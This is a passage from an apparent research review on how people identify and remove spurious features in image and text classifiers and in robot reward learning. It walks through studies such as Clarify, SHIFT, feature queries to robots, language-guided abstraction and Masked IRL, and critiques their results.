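In a separate case study, the researchers used the interface themselves on ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes of objects, and listed 31 faults. For example, the classifier recognised sliding doors in buildings but missed every one on a car. Retraining raised accuracy on the images affected by these faults from 21.1% to 28.7%, while overall accuracy fell by 0.2 points. An automatic method for describing such faults did worse. Its top keyword for the bighorn sheep was "goat", and retraining on its keywords slightly lowered accuracy on the images they picked out. Because experts used the interface in this case study, the results don't show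 what an ordinary user would find with it.

### Is it easier to say what is wrong?

Lee and colleagues argue that users should supply "negative knowledge", telling a model what not to rely on instead of what to use. They give two reasons. First, much of what people know is tacit. Most of us can recognise a duck, for example, but would struggle to write down how we do it. Second, a model that mostly works has only a few faults, while it could usefully draw on many concepts.

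Both reasons are plausible, but the study didn't test either, because no participants had to list what matters. In Peng's pilot, all five participants failed to pick out the relevant features, which seems to support the argument, but they weren't shown sorted successes and failures. Perhaps people find it easier to name faults, or perhaps they find any question easier once the evidence is sorted into two columns. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by showing two groups the same columns and asking one group what should matter and the other what should not.

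Some participants found the negative task hard. One wrote that "finding that weakness was hard", and another found it "more difficult than I thought" to come up with phrases.

Also, naming a few faults is easy only if they have already caused visible mistakes on labelled examples. If every waterbird in the validation images were on water, the right-hand column would contain almost nothing useful, and the user would have no reason to suspect the background.

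### Judging a model without seeing its errors sorted

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained classifiers of dog breeds and asked 200 people how likely they would be to recommend one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some of the classifiers relied on an artefact that the researchers had added to the images of one breed, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the artefact to other images made it switch to that breed more than 85% of the time. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before, and 52 had no familiarity with the subject, so the group was more expert than most.

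The researchers warned one of two randomly assigned groups that the model might rely on spurious signals. They also varied the explanations participants saw. SmoothGrad produces a heat map of the pixels that influenced the prediction. TCAV scores how much the prediction depends on each concept in a list. Influence functions identify the training images that most affected the prediction. In a control condition, participants saw only the predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

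| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

No group conclusively rejected the faulty model without a warning, and only the people who had concept scores did so with one. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the explanations were ineffective unless people already knew what to look for, and often even then. This is slightly too harsh. People who saw only predictions would have recommended the faulty model, and all three explanations lowered the median rating from around "probably" to the midpoint of 3, a statistically significant change. The explanations made people hesitate, but a 3 doesn't show that they had noticed the model was looking at the tag, and the people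 with influential training images gave the sound model a 3 as well.

Measurements of the heat maps help explain the hesitation. The researchers compared each map with an ideal one that highlights only the artefact, on a similarity scale where values above 0.75 are high. For dog images with a tag, SmoothGrad's maps scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when it didn't, so the maps give a user almost no way to tell the two models apart. With a blurred background, the map for the faulty model scored only 0.30, which means it barely showed the fault. Concept scores gave fewer false alarms, but someone must first think to test the right concept.

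These results are compatible with Clarify's, because Clarify's participants had more help. They read in their fill-in sentence that the AI was often wrong, which served as a warning, and they could see where it was wrong from the sorted images. A robot's owner gets a similar warning when the robot crashes into a table. Before that, the owner is like Adebayo's unwarned participants and shouldn't expect to discover a hidden fault by inspecting explanations.

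*UNMASK* (2026) automates some of this inspection. It screens text classifiers by collecting texts in which a surface cue is present but points to the wrong label. It then tests whether the classifier predicts that wrong label more often on these texts than on texts without the cue. Clarify's users did much the same by eye when they looked for errors that occur together with a feature.

### Crowd workers and a network's internal features

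Another way to help people is to show them one piece of the network at a time. A network computes many internal features, numbers that rise when some pattern appears in the input, and its last layer adds them up to choose a label. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, made these features manageable to inspect by retraining the last layer so that each ImageNet class depended on 20 to 30 of them instead of 2,048, with a small loss of accuracy.

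They then showed online crowd workers six photographs that strongly activated the same internal feature, three from each of two classes. The workers said whether the photographs shared a pattern, described it in a few words, and judged for each class whether the pattern was part of the object or its surroundings. Five workers assessed each of 1,000 pairs of classes for each network. Workers found a common pattern in 20% more cases for the simplified network than for the original.

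Some of the workers' descriptions proved accurate when the researchers tested them. Workers had identified water as part of the surroundings for the class "snorkel" and chain-link fences as part of the surroundings for "ballplayer". When the researchers pasted water or a fence into pictures of other things, the network's prediction changed to "snorkel" or "ballplayer". These examples were hand-picked, but they show that people with no training can describe a pattern accurately enough to predict a model's mistakes.

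The workers' judgements about relevance are less informative. Wong and colleagues defined a spurious pattern as one in the surroundings, because people can check this easily. The workers therefore judged only where the fence was, since the researchers had already decided that fences shouldn't count. However, someone sorting holiday photographs might accept water as evidence of a snorkel.

Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, used crowd workers' answers to change small text classifiers with 30 internal features each. For each feature, ten workers saw a cloud of the phrases that activated it and chose the class the phrases indicated, or answered that "it could be either". If the majority disagreed with how the network used the feature, the researchers switched it off with a relevance mask and retrained the last layer.

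Where the irrelevant features were easy to recognise, this worked well. One classifier had learned to tell Christian from atheist newsgroup posts partly by the names of frequent posters, such as Keith and Schneider. The workers' answers switched off about 14 of its 30 features. Its score on similar posts fell slightly, from 0.853 to 0.828, but on web pages from elsewhere it rose from 0.731 to 0.799. (The score is macro F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and averages over the classes.)

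The results for gender bias were mixed. When the task was to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies, the workers' answers reduced one measure of bias from 0.338 to 0.149 and another from 0.250 to 0.163. But when the task was to detect abusive comments, their answers made the bias worse, even though the instructions had firmly told them not to treat gendered words as evidence for either class.

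Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found many internal features that responded both to gender and to something relevant, in phrases such as "his surgical expertise" or "these girls are terrible". Workers reasonably called these features relevant, so they stayed on. A single annotator who switched off every feature that involved gendered words reduced most of the bias measures, but this removed 18 of the abuse classifier's 30 features, and the classifier lost 4% of its score on the original data. Keeping or deleting such features is partly wrong either way, so even very careful workers could not have given a clean answer.

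### Removing internal features from a language model

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, tried to solve the problem of mixed features before asking for anyone's judgement. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite a model's internal state x as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x = Σᵢ fᵢ(x)vᵢ + b + ε(x).

Each vᵢ is a pattern, fᵢ(x) is how strongly it is present, b is a constant and ε(x) is the part the dictionary does not capture. Most of the fᵢ(x) are zero for any given text, which tends to make each pattern specific enough for a person to interpret. In the same paper, crowd workers rated such patterns significantly easier to interpret than individual neurons.

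The researchers built a difficult case for their method, SHIFT. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. Clarify would be hard to use here, because data of this kind contains no male nurses for the classifier to get wrong. SHIFT doesn't need errors, because it estimates how much the classifier's performance would change if each internal feature were set to zero, and keeps the features with a large effect. The researchers looked at the texts that activated each of the 67 features it kept, judged 55 to be irrelevant to profession (many promoted words associated with women), and set those to zero.

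Worst-group accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and to 89.0% after further training on the same biased data. A classifier trained on balanced data reached 91.9%. The researchers also had a program use labelled examples to pick the 55 features that contributed most to predicting gender. Removing those features raised accuracy to only 62.9%, so the human judgements were at least as good as those of a program with better data.

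However, Marks and colleagues judged the features themselves. They had built the dataset around gender, so they knew what kind of feature to look for, although the method doesn't formally require this knowledge. Given how much a warning mattered to Adebayo's participants, someone without it might have done worse. The experiment also covered only one pair of professions and a language model with 70 million parameters, which was tiny even in 2024. SHIFT remains a standard illustration, and the 2026 review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* describes it as a person removing features by hand. In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes features during fine-tuning, but researchers again judged which ones to remove.

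In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six computer science graduate students to mark the concepts that seemed spurious in image classifiers. These classifiers first score a set of concepts, such as "beach" or "hooked seabird beak", and then predict the label from those scores. The students were outsiders to the project but not lay users. On Waterbirds, deleting the concepts they marked from one type of classifier lowered worst-group accuracy from 25.8% to 13.9%, even though their choices were broadly right.

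The classifier had only 10 to 30 concepts and had relied heavily on the background, so few useful concepts remained after the deletion. Ordinary retraining then raised worst-group accuracy to only 33.2%, because the classifier replaced the deleted concepts with new background ones such as "water" and "bamboo". Enouen and Galhotra did better by also using the students' answers during retraining. Their method uses the classifier's own scores for the rejected concepts to estimate which images have a misleading background, and gives more weight to those where bird and background don't match. It also blends pictures of the rejected concepts into other training images. This raised worst-group accuracy to 51.9%, though results varied widely between sessions (the standard deviation was 16 points). On a second type of classifier with 100 to 200 concepts, deletion alone raised accuracy from 71.9% to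 74.4%, and the full method raised it to 79.4%.

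## Studies in which robot learners ask people about features

A robot that learns from a person can ask about a feature during the lesson, before it has made any mistakes, whereas people who correct a classifier by describing its errors must wait for errors to appear. The idea comes from software that sorts documents, which can ask whether a particular word is a strong sign of a category. One answer can save the person from reading and labelling many documents. For a robot, one answer about how to hold a bottle might replace several more demonstrations of pouring.

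### Questions that learners ask

In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) distinguished three kinds of question. A robot learning to pour can pour once and ask whether it did so correctly (a label query). It can hold the bottle in a new position and ask the person to show it how to continue (a demonstration query). Or it can ask a general question about an aspect of the task, such as whether the height of the bottle matters (a feature query).

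One study put people in the robot's place to find out what kind of question they naturally ask. Twelve participants watched two videos of each of four tabletop tasks, such as stacking coloured circles to represent making a sandwich. They then questioned the experimenter and tried the tasks themselves. Each participant asked about 41 questions, and 82% of the questions were feature queries, which took four forms.

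| Form | Example from the study | Share of feature queries |
|---|---|---|
| Does it matter? | "Does the way in which I grasp this matter?" | 28% |
| Does it have to be this? | "Small circles are always one red and some blues?" | 35% |
| Can it be this? | "Can I do the motion without tilting this?" | 27% |
| What can it be? | "How far do I lower it?" | 10% |

Cakmak and Thomaz call the "have to" form an invariance test, although a "yes" means that the policy should *not* ignore the feature. Most of these questions are narrower than "does it matter?", and sometimes they need to be. For example, someone who accepts a mug of any colour but red can't properly answer "does colour matter?" with a yes or a no.

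Participants accompanied 59% of their feature queries with an action or gesture, such as trying several grips while asking whether the grip mattered. Seeing the options may also help the person who answers, since people in Peng's pilot forgot that a goal's shape mattered when they had seen only one shape.

In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda. Simon then asked scripted questions. Its feature queries were about whether to keep the soda bottle's orientation at the start and whether it could pour the soda from different heights. Thirteen participants judged feature queries the smartest kind, but only five found them the easiest to answer, while ten chose label queries. A feature query took 7.2 seconds to answer on average, or 4.1 seconds excluding people who needed to hear it again, compared with 24 seconds for a new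 demonstration.

Cakmak and Thomaz didn't check whether the answers were right, and the robot didn't learn from them. Some answers were less definite than they sounded. Fifteen people answered the feature queries with a plain yes or no, but one participant remarked that the right pouring height "depended". Another said yes to a way of pouring cereal and later explained that it would work only with a full box. A robot given only the "yes" would pour the same way from a half-empty box. The researchers recommend that robots learn to understand "sometimes".

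### Asking for the reason behind a preference

A feature question can also accompany a simpler one. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, showed people two ways for a simulated car to drive and asked which they preferred. They then asked which of seven features, such as speed or distance to other cars, was most responsible for the preference. They modelled the probability of naming feature f as

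P(f | θ) ∝ exp( β · θ_f · |Φ_f(A) − Φ_f(B)| ),

where θ_f is how much the person cares about the feature, Φ_f(A) and Φ_f(B) are its totals over the two drives, and β is how reliably the person answers. A driver may care most about distance to other cars, but if the two drives differ only in speed, the model expects the answer "speed". Leaving a feature unnamed therefore doesn't declare it irrelevant. It may matter a great deal and simply not have differed in that pair. The answers shift the robot's estimate a little at a time, so a single mistake does limited damage.

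In a pilot with a few users, people also answered preference questions more reliably when a feature question came with them. Their estimated reliability was 5.65, against 1.6 for preference questions alone. Under the model, a person choosing between two drives whose value to them differs by 0.5 would pick the better one 94% of the time instead of 69%. The feature question may not explain all of the improvement, because the algorithm that asked it also chose pairs of drives that differed in fewer ways, which are easier to compare.

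The main study had ten students, all with at least a year's driving experience. Each answered 20 questions of each type, and the researchers learned one reward function from each set. Participants then compared the drives that the two reward functions produced in ten new traffic situations, and they chose the drive based on feature questions 74% of the time. The researchers matched the number of questions but not the time or effort, and a two-part question takes more work to answer. Participants still rated the usefulness of the feature questions 5.8 out of 7.

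Simulations in the same paper suggest that letting people say "I don't know" about a feature works better than forcing them to guess, though the evidence is thin. For one set of true preferences, the robot assigned roughly correct weights a probability of 0.8 with this option and 0.6 without it. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) also treats what people choose to mention as evidence of what matters to them.

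### Picking features from a list

Basu's participants explained their own preferences, so nobody could check whether their answers were correct. Sorting objects allows a check, because a robot given good features will sort more accurately. In *An HRI Approach to Feature Selection*, Bullard, Chernova and Thomaz (2016) asked crowd workers which of 16 features would help a robot tell bowls from cups, pitchers and plates, or sort four types of groceries. The researchers kept each feature that at least half of the workers had picked.

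For the dishes, a classifier that used only the features workers chose did worse on average than one that used every feature, and for the groceries it did about as well. Bullard and colleagues concluded that untrained users cannot reliably select useful features. The list of features may have been part of the problem, because it included items such as the ratio of an object's surface area to its volume. When asked what else would help, workers suggested weight, material and whether the object had a handle.

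Two years later, the same researchers got a better result in *Human-Driven Feature Selection for a Robotic Agent Learning Classification Tasks from Demonstration* (2018). They brought 30 people on a university campus to a table of real groceries. Ten selected the features a robot should use from a list of 84, ten crossed out the features it should ignore, and ten chose example objects for the robot to learn from.

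With 12 training examples, the lists from both feature groups produced significantly more accurate classifiers than using all 84 features or letting an algorithm choose. With 100 examples, the algorithm caught up. Asking should help most when there are few examples, because a person, unlike an algorithm, doesn't need data to discover that a feature is useless. The example objects, which the researchers had expected to work better than naming features, gave no significant improvement with 12 training examples.

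The task was easier than the length of the list suggests. Of the 84 features, 51 described the robot's own position and joints or the noise in the room, and 19 described where the object was. Only 14 described the object itself, by its colour, size, shape, texture or weight. People could rule out many features once they saw that, for example, the angle of the robot's elbow can't distinguish a lemon from a soup can. The 2016 list had few features that were so easy to rule out, which may explain part of the difference between the studies.

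Selecting useful features worked significantly better than crossing out useless ones, at both amounts of data. This challenges Lee and colleagues' argument that people should tell a model what *not* to rely on. Bullard and colleagues leave the reason to future work, but a plausible explanation is how each method treats the features people overlook. When people cross out features, the overlooked ones stay in, and with 12 examples every extra feature gives the classifier another chance to fit a spurious correlation. When people select features, the overlooked ones are left out, which is harmless if most of the list is useless. If most of the features mattered, crossing out could work better.

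The p-values also make the difference look more certain than it is. The researchers tested each person's list on ten training samples and counted the results as separate observations, so each group of ten people contributed a hundred.

A follow-up survey of 48 students supports the idea that wording matters. The students' majority choices largely agreed with published lists of useful features for playing Pac-Man and for steering a robot through a crowd. The majority choices failed for the task of telling fire from smoke in thermal images, where the options included the skewness and entropy of pixel intensities. People can evidently choose among features they understand, but a majority vote doesn't show how often one owner, choosing alone, would make a mistake.

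### Why demonstrations can't separate indifference from inattention

A robot may still need to ask questions after watching several demonstrations. In the coffee-carrying example of Merker and colleagues, the robot can't tell whether the person is indifferent to the laptop or was too busy with the cup to attend to it. In the numerical example that follows, θ is again how much the laptop matters to the person, and β is how reliably the person acted on it.

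Suppose there are two equally convenient paths across the table. The wide path avoids the laptop and has a feature value of 1, and the close path has a value of 0. With everything else equal, the model gives

P(wide path) = exp(βθ) / (exp(βθ) + 1).

| Person | Weight θ | Attention β | βθ | Chance of the wide path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about the laptop and attends to it | 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
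| Doesn't care about the laptop | 0 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Cares, but is busy keeping the cup level | 2 | 0 | 0 | 50% |

A person who doesn't care about the laptop and a person who was too distracted to consider it produce the same data. The robot should treat them differently, because the indifferent person would be happy with either path, while the distracted person would be upset to see coffee pass over the keyboard. Standard methods assume that people attend equally to every feature, so they would give the laptop a weight of zero in both cases. They would therefore wrongly conclude that the laptop doesn't matter to the distracted person, who never said so.

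If directing the person's attention to the laptop raises β to 1, the distracted person takes the wide path 88% of the time, while the indifferent person still takes it 50% of the time. New demonstrations therefore help distinguish the two, provided that the person does pay attention.

### From uneven demonstrations to a question

The method first looks for features that the person may have neglected. For each feature i, it computes the variance across n demonstrations,

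σᵢ² = (1/(n − 1)) · Σⱼ (φᵢ(τⱼ) − φ̄ᵢ)²,

where φᵢ(τⱼ) is the feature's total over demonstration j and φ̄ᵢ is the average of those totals. A feature that someone controls carefully should vary little. But "little" means different things for a cup's tilt and for a distance, so the raw number needs a standard of comparison.

Merker and colleagues obtained one by simulating demonstrators who attended to every possible combination of features. For each feature, this yields two reference distributions: the variances to expect when people attend to it, and those to expect when they don't. The robot then scores every possible set U of neglected features by

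P(U | σ₁², …, σₖ²) ∝ P(U) · Πᵢ P(σᵢ² | oᵢ),

where oᵢ is 0 if feature i belongs to U and 1 otherwise. If the laptop distance varies as it does among simulated people who ignored it, and everything else varies as it does among people who paid attention, the set containing only the laptop wins. The term P(U) is a prior from a language model, which stops the robot from asking about an apple that happens to be on the table.

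The robot then tells the person, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. Someone concentrating on the laptop may let the cup tilt, so if the robot treated the old and new demonstrations alike, it could conclude that tilting is acceptable. To avoid this, when it estimates θ, it assumes that in the old demonstrations the person paid little attention to the laptop and close attention to everything else, and the reverse in the new ones.

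In simulation, with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, this method recovered the true reward faster than asking about randomly chosen features. It nearly matched a version that was given the features the demonstrator had neglected. However, the simulated people attended perfectly to any feature the robot named.

### The study on a real arm

To see whether real people would do so, the researchers recruited 12 participants, who guided a robot arm by hand as it carried a mug across a table. Each participant taught the robot in three ways. In one, the robot only asked for demonstrations. In another, it first performed the task using what it had learned so far. In the third, it named the neglected feature. Participants taught two tasks in each way, giving three demonstrations per task. In one task the robot had learned too little about the laptop, and in the other it had learned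 too little about keeping away from a person.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward | Workload (0–100) | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Performed the task | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

The change in reward measures how much the robot's chosen paths improved or worsened under the true objective, as a share of the range across all test paths. Naming the feature did significantly better than either alternative (p < .001). The gain was small, about 2% of the range, but without a named feature the extra demonstrations made the robot slightly worse. Workload and preference did not differ significantly. Some people who preferred to watch the robot first liked having a concrete path to correct. One who preferred no guidance said knowing what confused the robot made them "think a bit more".

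Most of the gain came from the reweighting. When the researchers weighted the demonstrations from the named-feature condition like the old ones, the change in reward fell from +0.021 to −0.017, the same as with no guidance. When they reweighted the demonstrations from all three conditions, the differences still favoured naming the feature but were no longer significant (p ≥ .183). Merker and colleagues reply that reweighting is justified only when the robot has told people what to attend to, because otherwise it can't determine what they attended to. That is a fair point about what a robot may assume, but the experiment doesn't show that naming a feature led people to give clearly better demonstrations of it.

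The distances are consistent with this. When the robot named the laptop, participants' average score for keeping away from it was 0.380, against 0.378 with no guidance, but the scores were more spread out. Some people took the robot's uncertainty as a request to show a safe working distance, so they moved closer than before, while others went as far away as they could. Naming a feature doesn't tell people what information the robot needs about it. Participants were also less careful with the features the robot hadn't named, as the reweighting assumes.

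The small effect on distance may be partly due to the instructions. The researchers told everyone all four goals (keep the mug upright, stay low over the table, avoid electronics, avoid people) and repeated them before each condition, so even participants without guidance had just heard that the laptop mattered. An owner at home would get no such reminder and might benefit more from hearing the feature named. Participants who tried to identify the neglected feature by watching the robot often got it wrong, much as Peng's participants struggled to diagnose a failure from behaviour alone.

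Because of the same instructions, the study tests directed attention, not whether people can judge relevance. Participants had no reason to answer that the laptop didn't matter, because the researchers had said that it did. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study doesn't show what people do when the robot asks about the wrong one. The participants were not complete novices either, and rated their experience with robots at 4.2 out of 7 on average.

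### Comparisons instead of new demonstrations

Asking a distracted teacher for more demonstrations means asking them to repeat a task they had trouble with. In the follow-up *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person pairs of simulated paths and asks which is better, as Basu's car did. The robot keeps what it learned about well-demonstrated features, discards what it learned about neglected ones, and moves weights towards zero for features that a language model labels irrelevant. It can also name the neglected feature and ask the person to focus on it when comparing paths.

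Twelve new participants tried all four combinations of a corrected or uncorrected starting estimate, with or without a named feature. After ten comparisons per task, correcting the estimate and naming the feature each improved the learned reward (p < .001 for both), and together they helped more than their separate effects would predict. Naming the feature also reduced workload from about 25 to 17. It had not reduced workload significantly when people had to move the arm. Participants' preferences again did not differ significantly. One participant wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and another liked being the one to balance the features.

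Simulations suggest that this discomfort points to a real problem. When the demonstrator had neglected a single feature, comparisons focused on that feature improved the reward at first and then made it worse, because the robot learned nothing more about how to balance that feature against the others. When the robot wrongly flagged a feature that the person had demonstrated well, it discarded a correct estimate and performed worse until further answers had replaced that estimate.

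The participants again learned the four goals in advance, and the robot again named the right feature. A person who disagreed about relevance would also have trouble saying so, because the robot interprets each answer as evidence only about the feature it named. If the language model has wrongly marked the apple as irrelevant, choosing the path that avoids the apple can't restore that feature's weight. As a remedy, Merker and colleagues had suggested in the earlier paper that the robot name the uncertain feature and ask whether it matters before collecting any demonstrations. Cakmak and Thomaz's participants asked that question unprompted in 2012, but neither 2026 study included it.

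## Simulations in which a language model lists what to ignore

Answering a robot's questions about features still requires a person to think in those terms. Most people would rather say "bring me something to drink water out of" and have the robot work out that a bowl will do, a letter-shaped block won't, and colour doesn't matter. In language-guided abstraction (Peng and colleagues, 2024), the user gives an instruction and a language model derives the list of relevant features that people in earlier studies had to write themselves.

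### From an instruction to a masked image

The method first uses software to turn the camera image into a text list of the objects in view and their properties. A language model then picks out the features that matter for the instruction. Finally, the system turns the shortened list back into an image in which the pixels of relevant objects are ones and all other pixels are zeros. The policy learns from demonstrations paired with these masked images and never receives the instruction.

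Most of the experiments used VIMA, the simulated tabletop from the 2023 study. For each command, the researchers asked GPT-4 more than a hundred yes-or-no questions, one for every object type and every colour, such as whether the target could be a bowl or whether it could be dark red. For "Bring me the heart", GPT-4 accepted one object type and every colour, which amounts to marking colour as irrelevant.

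This is hard deletion, because an object that gets a "no" disappears from the image. A more cautious version also gave the policy the original image. Both versions performed better than ordinary imitation learning when colours changed or a distracting object appeared.

### The model's lists and people's lists

Peng and colleagues recruited 18 participants aged 22 to 44 from around MIT to test whether people would write better lists. In one condition, participants typed out the acceptable object types and colours for each command, with a full list to copy from. In the other, they accepted or changed answers that GPT-4 had already filled in. Every participant completed both conditions, and half started with each. The researchers then trained policies on the two sets of human lists and on GPT-4's uncorrected lists, using 10 to 50 demonstrations per task.

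Correcting GPT-4's list took significantly less time than writing one by hand (p < .001 on every task). Across 13 tasks, policies trained with GPT-4's uncorrected lists, the corrected lists, and the handwritten lists had about the same success rates, all higher than without a list. The paper gives the times and success rates only in plots.

The language model saved time partly because the form was slow to fill in. To say that a heart could be any colour, a participant had to copy out some 80 colours, because the form had no way to write "colour doesn't matter", which would have taken a few seconds. The comparison therefore shows that a language model is faster than a person listing acceptable values, but not whether it is faster than a person naming an irrelevant feature.

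The success rates are also weak evidence about whether users know better than the model. Three of the researchers wrote the "true" list for each task, and the test scenes came from those lists, so disagreeing with the researchers could only lower a participant's success rate. The appendix prints both GPT-4's lists and the researchers' lists, and neither set is reliable.

| Command | GPT-4's answer | The researchers' answer |
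|---|---|---|
| Something to drink water out of | Bowl, container | Bowl, container, pan |
| A consonant with a warm colour | G, M, R, T, V | G, M, R, V |
| A vowel with multiple colours | Accepts plain yellow, rejects red swirl | Rejects plain yellow, accepts red swirl |

Leaving out the pan is a wrong declaration by the researchers' standard, because a robot with this list cannot see pans. But few people drink from a pan, and many would agree with GPT-4. GPT-4 is also right about T, which the researchers seem to have forgotten. It is plainly wrong about yellow. For the warm colours, it accepted a dark red and green stripe but rejected an ordinary red and green one. Such inconsistencies can easily arise when every candidate is a separate question.

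### Preferences that the instruction leaves out

The instruction "throw away the can" doesn't mention a drill on the floor, so language-guided abstraction would delete the drill from the image, and the robot might walk over it. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (Peng, Bobu and colleagues, 2024) uses demonstrations to find unstated preferences, such as avoiding the drill.

Their system searches for two demonstrations in which the person moved differently although the masked images were the same. If someone walked straight across a shirt but went around a drill, something outside the instruction made the difference. The system describes both scenes to GPT-4 and asks which preferences could explain the change, with a probability pᵢ for each. It then computes the entropy of the answer,

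H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

which is zero when GPT-4 puts all the probability on one explanation and grows as the probability spreads out. If H is below 1.0, the system adopts the most likely preference. Otherwise it asks the user. With natural logarithms, two equally likely explanations give 0.69, so the system would pick one without asking, while three give 1.10 and lead to a question.

When the preference was common, such as avoiding hot or sharp objects, the system worked without asking anyone. It tended to do better than language-guided abstraction across nine simulated tasks, though the advantage was significant in only four. Demonstrations of avoiding a drill were enough for a real legged robot to also avoid a laptop but walk across a pair of trousers.

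Twelve people aged 18 to 29 took part in a study of more personal preferences, such as a favourite food. They read short background stories, such as one about guests coming to dinner, and either stated a preference in their own words or edited GPT-4's list of features. Stating a preference took much less effort and caused less frustration (p < .001 for both). Policies trained on the stated preferences also did significantly better than policies from language-guided abstraction without asking any questions.

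Here the researchers judged success against each participant's own edited list, which was better than using a list they had written themselves. But the edited lists began as GPT-4's suggestions, and people may have kept some suggestions only because they were already there. The researchers defend the standard by citing earlier evidence that people can select features to suit their own preferences, including studies by Cakmak and Thomaz (2012) and Bullard and colleagues (2018). That evidence is weaker than they suggest, because Cakmak and Thomaz never checked their participants' answers, and Bullard's participants chose features for recognising groceries, which involved no personal preference.

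### Adding features one at a time

A list of features can also start short and grow. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024), the robot plans the best path it can with the features it knows. A language model compares this path with a person's demonstration, names one feature that would explain the difference, such as distance to a laptop, and writes code to compute it. The robot learns new weights for its features and plans again, until its path is close enough to the demonstration.

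A short starting list can produce many wrong declarations, but here, unlike in language-guided abstraction, the demonstrations can expose them. In a simulated coffee-carrying task where the hidden preference was to keep away from the laptop, the method scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 (the worst path) to 1 (the best). When the language model instead listed every feature it considered relevant at the outset, the score was 0.53, compared with 0.37 for random paths. Such one-shot lists tended to include many irrelevant features, which are missed declarations. When the hidden preference concerned distance to a person, the method did no better than a language model that wrote the whole reward function by itself (0.66 versus 0.67).

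The researchers used the true features to judge whether a path was close enough, but a real robot would not have access to these. They suggest that a user could judge this instead. They acknowledge that the method works only where the language model's predictions match what the person wants.

### Masked IRL: a penalty instead of a deletion

Masked IRL, by Hwang and colleagues, keeps the model-written list but treats it as less final. IRL stands for inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates a reward function from demonstrations. In the simulation, a robot arm carries a mug across a table with a laptop on it and a person beside it. Nineteen numbers describe the state: three for the gripper's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.

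For each demonstration and its instruction, GPT-4o produces a relevance mask of 19 ones and zeros, one for each component of the state. If the instruction is "Stay away from the laptop", a correct mask has ones for the positions of the gripper and the laptop, and zeros for the other 13 components. The reward function takes the state and the instruction. During training, the system adds a random number between 0 and 1 to each component with a zero in the mask, one at a time, and penalises any resulting change in the reward, with a weight of λ.

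Suppose the mask marks the person's position as irrelevant, but nudging that position changes the score from 2.0 to 1.7. This adds 0.3 to the penalty, or 3 to the total loss at the λ of 10 used in the simulations. Training will remove the score's dependence on the position unless the reward function would fit the demonstrations much worse without it. Nudging the laptop adds no penalty, because its entries in the mask are ones.

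Deletion instead sets the masked components to zero. Because zero is also a valid coordinate, the network may be unable to distinguish a deleted laptop from one at the origin.

To compare the two, the researchers simulated people who cared about up to five features, such as the mug's tilt or its distance from the laptop. Each feature could count positively, negatively or not at all, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 preferences, excluding the case where no feature counts. They trained on 40 preferences, fine-tuned on 30 new ones, and measured how often the learned reward function scored the better of two paths higher.

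The baseline was the same kind of network with the same instructions but no mask. Masked IRL matched its performance with up to 4.7 times less data, though the abstract presents this figure as a maximum and the results section as an average. Deletion needed up to 33% more data than the penalty, so most of the saving seems to come from having a mask at all.

Deletion also beat the baseline when the masks were perfect. It did poorly with GPT-4o's masks, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. More data usually helps, but here it made the results worse, probably because deletion removes a wrongly masked laptop from the new demonstrations too. The penalty still beat the baseline with the same imperfect masks. It may also have benefited from using one reward function for all the preferences, since a laptop wrongly masked in one demonstration was often correctly unmasked in others.

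Even so, mask errors led the robot to choose worse paths. On a real arm, with 1,200 demonstrations from two experts who followed assigned preferences, the researchers measured regret, the gap between the path the robot chose and the best one available. Compared with the baseline, Masked IRL reduced regret by 59.4% with perfect masks and by 44.8% with GPT-4o's, so about a third more regret remained with GPT-4o's masks.

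### Which errors clarification removes

People often leave out part of what they mean. Hwang and colleagues imitated this with commands that lacked an object ("Stay away") or a relation ("Table"). Before producing a mask, they had GPT-5 compare the demonstration with the shortest path and rewrite the command in full. If the arm had curved around the laptop, "Stay away" should become "Stay away from the laptop". The rewritten commands included the right one 76.4% of the time.

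The researchers then compared the masks with the components that are actually relevant. Precision is the share of components marked relevant that really are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant components that the mask keeps. The last two columns below, calculated from precision and recall, show how many irrelevant components the mask keeps and how many relevant ones it misses for every 100 relevant components.

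| Instruction | Precision | Recall | Irrelevant components kept | Relevant components masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.53 | 0.91 | 80 | 9 |
| Clarified | 0.71 | 0.88 | 37 | 12 |
| Clear from the start | 0.79 | 1.00 | 27 | 0 |

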